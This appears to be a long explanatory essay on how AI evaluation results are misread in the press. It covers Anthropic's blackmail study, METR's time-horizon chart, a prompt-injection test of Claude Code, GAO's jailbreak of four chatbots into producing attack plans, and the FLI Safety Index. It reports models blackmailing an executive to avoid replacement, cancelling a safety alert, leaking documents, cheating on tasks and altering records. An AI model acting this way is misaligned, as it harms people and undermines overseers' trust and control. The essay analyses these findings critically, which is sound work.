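By February 2026, the story was mostly about Claude again. The host of McGregor's session asked whether the model had been "ready to kill someone", and McGregor said yes. Green wrote that everything McGregor described had been in the system card for nine months, but the killing scenario came from the June study. In that study, Claude Opus 4 cancelled the alert in 65% of runs, and models from Google, xAI and DeepSeek did so more often.

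### Congress and David Sacks

The test came up at a congressional hearing on AI competition with China, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about research in which Claude had "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, suggested that safety testing could reduce such risks. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes this account from the commentator Peter Wildeford.

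Dunn wrongly called the engineer the "chief engineer", but the question was otherwise reasonable. A legislator can ask a company what it plans to do about such a result without believing that chatbots are blackmailing people.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that researchers can easily push a model towards "a headline-grabbing result". Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports that Sacks went further on television in 2026, saying that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times, that blackmail was "really the only logical result", and that the AI was following instructions rather than scheming.

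Sacks was right that the researchers had worked to produce blackmail. Anthropic says so in the June post but doesn't give the number of revisions, so the figure of 200 comes only from Sacks. Lynch told Transformer that the aim was to "purposely create a demo which is as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks.

The claim that blackmail was the only logical result is much weaker. The prompt gave models a reason to blackmail, but every model could have accepted being replaced, and blackmail rates under the same prompt ranged from 0% to 96% across models.

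The results don't fit well with the idea that the models were just following instructions either. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone. In one version of the test, they told Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage. This greatly reduced its blackmail rate, from 96% to 37%, but the model still often disobeyed.

Sacks also said that nobody had seen this behaviour outside a test in the year since the study. Anthropic had written in June 2025 that it knew of no real cases. This is some evidence that the situation is uncommon, though companies might not notice or report every incident.

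Fox Business also aired a mistake in the other direction. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". The researchers had given the models access to the emails, and the models misused the information in them.

### The 2026 sequel

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributed the behaviour mostly to the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and said later training had not done enough to discourage it. When Anthropic developed Claude 4, nearly all of the training for good behaviour used ordinary chat conversations that did not show a model using tools as an agent.

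The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned, probably from science fiction, to expect AI characters to behave. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model had partly stopped playing the character Anthropic had trained it to play.

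Anthropic announced that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the test, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. In a footnote, Anthropic added that Sonnet 4.5 had scored well under 1%, and listed six models with a score of zero, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7. It also warned there that more recent models might have learned about the test from their training data, since the test and discussion of it were by then public.

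That problem doesn't affect Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had completed its initial training before publishing the June study. But Haiku 4.5 has a different problem, because it and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. This matters because Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The perfect scores are therefore hard to interpret for both the older and the newer models.

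Anthropic's experiments give better evidence of real progress. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with models whose initial training also predated the June study, so those models could not have read about it. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. These conversations were very different from the tests, which suggests that the training changed more than the model's response to one famous scenario.

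Much of the press reported this as a solved problem. Palat wrote in Gulf News (*Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*) that Anthropic claimed to have "fully removed" the behaviour from newer models. The article did not mention the warning about training data. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* said the problem was "now considered solved". The Jerusalem Post was more cautious and reported that Anthropic still treated it as an active safety problem.

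Some of the new coverage left out caveats that made the result less reassuring, whereas the 2025 coverage had tended to leave out caveats that made the result less alarming. TyrunDemeg101, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, did notice the footnote, quoting it and calling it more interesting than the headline figure. But reporters didn't need to read the footnotes to find a broader warning, because Anthropic had said in the main text that its methods could not rule out situations in which Claude would "choose to take catastrophic autonomous action".

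Later in 2026, Anthropic reported other concerning behaviour in new simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. A score of zero on the blackmail test is not direct evidence about any of these behaviours.

### Whether "blackmail" implies a motive

Some of the argument is about words such as "blackmail" and "scheming". In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argued in "Lessons from a Chimp" that such words invite readers to assume human motives that the evidence hasn't established. The paper critiqued research into AI scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the model's developers or users don't share. It compared the field to research in the 1970s, when scientists excited by the idea of talking to apes read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

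Transformer also quotes Summerfield and colleagues as complaining that many studies relied on anecdotes and lacked "hypotheses and control conditions". The June blackmail study did have control conditions, and its results depended heavily on them. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote that study, told Transformer that the criticisms "don't apply across the board", and Summerfield and colleagues said that some of the research was good. The criticism about controls applies more to the May system card, where Anthropic presented the blackmail result without one.

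"Blackmail" is a fair name for what the agent did, whatever its motive. In one message in the June post, it told an executive to "Cancel the 5pm wipe" and promised to keep the affair confidential in return. If an agent sent this to a real person, the recipient would face the same threat whether the agent feared being shut down, was pursuing an assigned goal or was imitating a character from a story. Calling the message "inappropriate output" would hide that threat.

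This reply works less well for "scheming". Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, told Transformer that scheming "requires intent", and the word also suggests concealment. In the system card, Anthropic said that Opus 4 nearly always described its extreme actions openly. Anthropic also found little evidence of hidden goals. Headlines that the model "will scheme" had some basis in Apollo's tests of the early version, but they don't describe the blackmail test well.

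Motive matters for predicting what a model will do next. If Opus 4 had a stable desire to survive, it should resist replacement in many situations. Anthropic saw no sign of that in more ordinary work, including AI safety research, where the issue might have come up. Self-preservation also can't explain all the results in the June study. When the researchers guaranteed that the models would not be replaced but gave them a goal that conflicted with the company's, every model leaked confidential documents in at least some runs.

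The explanation based on stories has problems too. In one experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. If the model had simply been playing along with a fiction, one might expect the opposite. But as the researchers acknowledged, a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its actions. The model could also follow the pattern of a story without identifying the situation as fictional.

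The question alone seems to have reduced the blackmail. Opus 4 said the situation was real in 21.4% of the 500 runs and a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. Even if it had blackmailed in every run without a verdict, the overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the rate for either version in the table. A strong and settled drive to survive probably would not have weakened so easily.

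The language of motives came partly from the researchers. In the June post, Anthropic wrote that models "intentionally choose harmful actions" and described their reasoning as deliberate and strategic, so VentureBeat's statement that the systems "deliberately chose" harm was close to the original. But Anthropic also admitted in the post that it did not know how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, from faulty reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up. A reporter could accurately have written that the model threatened to expose an affair when its only other option was to accept replacement, but the evidence did not support saying that it did so because it wanted to live.

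## How METR's time-horizon chart is misread

Each point on METR's chart shows an AI model's release date and its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

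The chart has been influential well beyond AI research. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. They also credit the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development. But people who cite it often misunderstand what has doubled. For example, the British radio station Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

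### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person seconds, 157 take from about a minute to many hours, and five are long AI research problems from RE-Bench. A computer program marks each answer as a pass or a fail.

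METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than they would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

Next, each model attempts every task, usually six to eight times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them if necessary.

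The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit each model's results. The first, h, is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and it is the number on the chart. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon at any success rate p:

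horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated h at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, the part in brackets is 0.25. With an illustrative β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 289 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 29 minutes, which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon for the same model and results.

A steeper curve would narrow the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons. In a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quoted METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.8.

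The formula also shows why doubling a model's time horizon doesn't make it "twice as good". If h doubles and β stays at 0.6, the model's chance of completing a task as long as its old horizon rises from 50% to about 60%.

### What the hours mean

Because the chart is in hours, many people take the horizon to be the time a model can work alone. METR rejects this reading in its FAQ. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a list of corrections METR published in January 2026, Kwa described the horizon as the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

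Models fail some tasks well below their time horizon and complete some above it, so the horizon isn't the length of the longest task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it that way before describing the curve correctly. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

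The horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tested. Kwa reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even a programmer's ordinary work differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knows the project would usually be faster. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, much of which depends on context and on dealing with other people.

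People make too much of small differences between models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are a bit more precise than that interval implies, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. But Kwa still thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

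Kwa also rejects the idea that any task shorter than the horizon is safe to hand over to a model, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula would give Opus 4.5 a 98% horizon of about 26 seconds, but that number is unreliable because the curve has only two parameters and fits poorly at the extremes. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. METR publishes no horizon for these success rates, so a manager can't use the chart to determine which tasks a model will do reliably.

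Treating the chart as a safety trend is the most important mistake for anyone asking whether AI is getting safer. Kwa calls the time horizon "an intuitive measure of AI capability compared to humans". METR uses it when assessing risks from models that act on their own, but like any capability test, it doesn't measure behaviour or safeguards.

If METR's reviewers count a run as a failure because the model cheated, a model that cheats often will get a shorter time horizon than an equally skilled one that doesn't. Someone who reads a short horizon as a sign of safety would then think the model that cheats is safer.

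Kwa doubts that caveats like these can survive online, whatever METR writes. Coast FM's "twice as good" appeared the month after Kwa's list, which fits that view, though it is only one story. METR has also contributed to the misreading. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis (2025) called the technical paper mostly responsible but complained that METR's blog and social media posts had dropped its qualifications. The blog post described the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", a phrase that omits the success rate. Social media users went further, with one post quoted by Marcus and Davis predicting that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour.

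### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fit had penalized large values of β (regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which moves a model back a little over two months on the seven-month trend. The cut is also small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published.

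Later that month, in a post for METR, Alexander Barry examined the other choices behind the estimates. The table gives the main results for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way, already included in the published intervals |
| Shape of the curve | Reasonable alternatives lower it by up to 35% |
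| Tasks that are publicly available | Removing them usually changes it by 5–10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40% |
| Errors in the human times | Correcting them might lower it by about 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

Most of these changes would lower the latest estimates, so METR's figures for the strongest models are more likely to be too high than too low. Barry found that reasonable choices generally gave results within the published intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

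One of Barry's checks shows that a model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. When Barry changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

A few tasks can also change a model's time horizon by hours. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because its high scores on RE-Bench no longer counted. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores were probably legitimate.

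### Whether the trend survives its critics

Marcus and Davis object to the chart's vertical axis. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length, so a tester could assemble one reasonable set of tasks that gave GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another that gave it 20 minutes. They therefore call METR's figure of four minutes "completely arbitrary". This is a good argument against treating a horizon as a fixed property of a model, but it is less effective against the trend, because METR gives every model the same tasks.

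Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, argues in more detail that the human times are badly inflated. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, from people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, so a slow worker could earn more. It also offered bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received one for speed. When METR compared its paid testers with its own engineers on problems from its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

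If that ratio held for the whole suite, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 4 hours 49 minutes to between 16 and 58 minutes of work by an engineer who knew the code. METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long experts take. So Witkin's criticism matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to replace experienced staff.

Witkin also worried that models had seen the answers in training. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify in the main part of the suite, 21 were public or had public solutions. Barry's check makes this less of a concern, since most models' horizons barely changed when METR removed the tasks it had published.

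Defenders of the chart usually argue that errors in the human completion times don't affect its slope. If every time were ten times too long, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. A very short task takes about the same time for anyone, but expertise could save many hours on a long one. If METR overstates the times for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones, real progress is slower than the chart suggests.

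Witkin is right that this would change the slope, but the effect over the whole period is modest. Kwa notes that the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Suppose the times were accurate for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. A 10,000-fold increase in the horizon would really be a 1,000-fold increase, or 10 doublings instead of 13.3. The doubling time would rise from seven months to a little over nine, which is still very fast growth.

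The recent trend is easier to distort than the long-run trend because it covers fewer doublings and relies on the longest tasks, most of which have no measured human time. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of these tasks could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025. So the evidence for the long-run slope is stronger than the evidence for the acceleration.

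When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the long-run doubling time barely moved, from 195.8 days with the old suite to 196.5 days with the new one (METR, 2026). The slope therefore didn't depend on the exact selection of tasks. However, the two suites share many tasks and the same general method, so this is not an independent replication, and it would not reveal a flaw common to both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving, with less robust data, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

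Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis is the most careful outside test of METR's statistics. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. The two statisticians instead estimated this relationship from METR's results for 26 models, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

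This gives some support to Lewis's argument in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that benchmark scores may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Equal distances on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains. But Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The rise is a real pattern in the test results, even if "hours" is an imperfect label for it.

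Whether the same trend holds in ordinary work is much less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam extrapolated the trend to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real internal work (about 12 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

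Naam derived the 26.7-hour horizon at 80% from a different index of AI capability, not from a METR measurement, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The internal tasks also differ from METR's, and Naam responds to critics who raised the problem of impossible tasks, which would lower any model's success rate. But it is hard to explain all of a 133-fold gap this way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. The long-run slope still holds for self-contained software tasks, but using it to forecast whole jobs would be a mistake.

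### At the edge of the suite

By early 2026, the best models could do nearly every task in METR's suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than twice the length of the suite's longest task, about 30 hours.

In May, METR added to the chart an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". It had not published horizons for some other notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR told readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, so a gap in it is not evidence that progress has slowed.

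METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The second half of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, for which METR estimated human completion times, and more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A forum post from earlier that year, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, describes a recent pace close to this, since a tenfold increase per year means a doubling every 3.6 months.

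Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

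Faisal's headline described the result as "a Week's Worth of Human Work", omitting the success rate and the restriction to certain kinds of task, though it added that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test". Naam's headline, a day earlier, called the charts "Wrong". A reader who saw only one of these headlines could conclude either that AI can do a normal employee's week of work or that METR's measurements are worthless.

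Faisal and Newsroom America also wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's main estimate in 2025 was seven months, and it mentioned four only as a possible faster pace for 2024. This mistake makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like a small change, when it means the horizon is doubling almost twice as fast as METR's main estimate in 2025.

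## How a single score becomes a verdict of safe or unsafe

A time horizon at least reaches the public as a number of hours. Many other test results reach the public as a verdict that usually covers far more than the test did, such as that a product is secure, that its safeguards failed, or that its maker gets an F.

### A perfect score

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced the results of a prompt injection test it had commissioned from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads. Trajectory Labs tested coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to the announcement, as quoted by Willison, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each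 action.

Thariq, an Anthropic engineer, wrote on Twitter that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for an agent that can see private data, read untrusted material and send information out. Willison said he would "love to believe" that Anthropic had solved the problem.

*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, by Crosley, reports a result of 0.00% for Opus 5, from 72 scenarios run ten times each. The two decimal places make the test look more precise than it was, since one success in 720 attempts would have been 0.14%.

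The highest true rate compatible with a result of zero depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were above about 0.4%, a test of 720 attempts would have had a better than 95% chance of producing at least one success.

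But repeated runs of the same scenario probably weren't independent. In the extreme case, if all ten runs of each scenario ended the same way, the test would amount to only 72 independent trials and the bound would rise to about 4%.

The truth is probably between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, 720 runs provide about as much information as 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, that is about 131 runs, which gives a bound of 2.3%. We can't estimate ρ from this test because every run had the same outcome.

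An attacker would need roughly 170 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success if the true success rate were 0.4%, but only 17 if it were 4%.

Both bounds also depend on the 72 scenarios being a fair sample of the attacks Claude Code will face, and more runs of the same scenarios can't show whether they are. If one real attack in ten used a method missing from the scenarios, and that method always worked, the true success rate would be at least 10%, but the test would still have measured zero.

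Keeping the scenarios from Anthropic strengthened the test, because the company couldn't have trained its models on them. But attackers can study the finished product and invent new attacks. Crosley reports that in August 2026 an outside researcher's attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in most runs, though the number of runs was small. Both results can be right if that attack was unlike the 72 scenarios. The commissioned test is good evidence that the models resist the kinds of attack it included, but it doesn't justify the word "defeating".

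### One test, two descriptions

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got the opposite result from a much smaller test. In spring 2026 its investigators obtained plans for terrorist attacks from all four chatbots they tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). GAO describes the test in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November. The agency randomly assigned two chatbots to each of two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each chatbot once. It labelled the chatbots A to D without revealing which was which.

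GAO wrote that its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, deleted content or suspended accounts, and that its investigators got around them with common techniques. Fortune's *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a blunter statement from Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for IT and cybersecurity: "In this case, those safeguards didn't work." The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 outlets, also quotes him as saying that the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies".

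Both descriptions are accurate. Walsh's description matters more to someone worried about a determined attacker, who will not stop at a refusal. The written version adds that a person who simply asked for an attack plan would probably have met some resistance.

GAO's test could easily have produced a reassuring score. Brinsa (2026) notes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. If GAO had stopped there, it could have reported an attack success rate of zero. But it allowed up to 24 working hours per platform, and after the investigators adapted their approach, they succeeded on each one in less than 12.

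The score also depends on what the tester counts. OpenAI told GAO that it reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, so more than 99% met its own standard. GAO judged the conversation as a whole and found that it yielded a usable plan. A safeguard can therefore work on nearly every individual response and still let a user collect information it should block.

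Walsh cautioned that the tests were not "a statistically significant sample". The calculation for Claude Code can be reversed to find the lowest plausible success rate. If the four tests were independent, success in all four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 47%. For any one company, a single success is compatible with a rate as low as 5%. The results therefore don't show how the companies rank or how often such an attempt would succeed.

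GAO's aim, however, was to describe how people could misuse commercial AI, and one success is enough to show that a misuse is possible, so dismissing the finding because of the sample size would also be a mistake. Readers have better reason to question what the chatbots added and how good the plans were. GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", but reported that the chatbots had assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. It called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out. Investigators consulted experts and visited sites to check this, but they could not verify every step, and some details were wrong.

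Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and OpenAI told ABC much the same about ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings, although it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of its system. The age of the models limits what the test shows about the products on sale in November, but it doesn't show that the newer models would have resisted, since nobody had published a repeat of the test.

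Few headlines included any of these details. ABC News' headline, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), came closest to GAO's account because it mentioned both the test and the safeguards. Nextgov's headline, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026), mentioned neither, though the page's summary line adds that guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans.

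Other headlines, such as Scripps News's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026), made GAO's test sound like a test of capability. GAO did learn something about capability, but the more important finding was that the safeguards had not stopped anyone from using that capability.

Fortune's headline, that Washington had "caught" four chatbots planning attacks, sounds like a propensity finding, as if the chatbots had been plotting on their own. It also tied the test to a week of outages at banks and airlines, which GAO's report didn't address. Lichtenberg's article was much more careful. It noted the lack of a link to the outages, told readers that "the caveats matter", and explained that each platform was tested on only one scenario, that the results were anonymous, and that the plans contained errors.

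The Associated Press and CBS News ran almost the same text under different headlines. The AP's was *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), which makes clear that investigators had drawn the plans out. CBS wrote in its headline that the platforms had planned an attack "when asked to", which implies that asking was enough. Mascaro did report that one platform had initially refused and that the other tests went similarly, but only well down the page.

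### Letter grades

Grades compress more information than either of these scores because they combine many kinds of evidence about a whole company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies twice a year. In the summer edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral came last with an F.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence, and each gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can give most weight to a benchmark score and another to a policy document. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American college scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades to get a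 domain score. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores.

Only four of the 37 indicators are collections of tests run on the models themselves. All four are in the Current Harms domain, which also covers watermarking, privacy and military use, among other things. If reviewers weighted the indicators in that domain equally, these four would determine about 7% of the overall grade. Recent models score almost the same on one of the four, HELM Safety.

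Most of the other indicators concern what companies publish, promise or permit, such as the quality of their whistleblowing policies. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute organised that statement, so companies score better on that indicator by agreeing with the index's publisher. The overall grade is mainly evidence about how responsible a company is, which is only one of the things people mean by "safer".

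Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai show how far the grade can diverge from the evidence on models.

| Domain | Indicators | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | D+ | F |
| Current Harms | 9 | D- | C- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | C- | D- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | D+ | F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | D+ | D |
| Overall | 37 | D+ (1.32) | D- (0.88) |

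Meta ranks fourth and Z.ai fifth, although Z.ai did better in the only domain that includes tests of models. Someone choosing between the two companies' chatbots could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the overall grade.

Changes in rank are even harder to interpret. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, the developer of Grok, had fallen from fourth to seventh. The institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Both improvements may be worthwhile, but Meta could have made them without changing any of its models.

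xAI had failed to return the survey for the first time, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. It also got an F for Current Harms, so Grok's behaviour may have contributed to the fall, but the rank doesn't show by how much. The method had changed slightly as well. The panel had a new member, and the institute had added two indicators to Current Harms, one on companies' responses to serious incidents and one on military use. Even a lower grade in that domain could therefore come from a company's military contracts while its models behaved exactly as before.

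Some differences are also too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ required 2.3. If three reviewers graded a domain and one raised OpenAI's grade by one step, such as from C to C+, its overall score would rise by about 0.017. Two such changes would restore the C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, in fifth and sixth place, were only 0.01 apart. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed.

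The institute relies mostly on public information, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices. It also can't independently verify what companies say.

There is still a good case for publishing grades, because the full report is more than 100 pages long and few people will compare nine companies' whistleblowing policies themselves. The Future of Life Institute argues that the index lets general readers compare companies' scattered commitments. Letter grades are also familiar, and the institute lists the New York Times, Nature and Reuters among the outlets that covered the previous edition. A fixed formula would be easier to reproduce than a panel's judgement, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

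The grades also contain information that a ranking or a headline about the winner would leave out. Reviewers mark against an absolute standard, so every company can do badly. Anthropic ranked first but received a D+ for Existential Safety, the domain on preparing for extreme risks from future systems.

Some of the comparisons don't depend on how the domains are weighted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than all six other companies in every domain. Readers can learn much more about the companies' published safety practices from that gap than from the order of fifth and sixth place.

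## Why caveats disappear as a finding is passed on

By the time a reader sees a headline about four chatbots planning terrorist attacks, an evaluator has written a report, a press office or company blog has announced it, a newsroom has turned it into a story, and perhaps a friend has shared the story or a chatbot has summarised it. In social amplification theory, each of these is a station that can strengthen or weaken the message. The best measurements of how messages change along the way come from research on health news, nuclear power, food and politics, so applying them to AI takes some judgement.

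### Press releases

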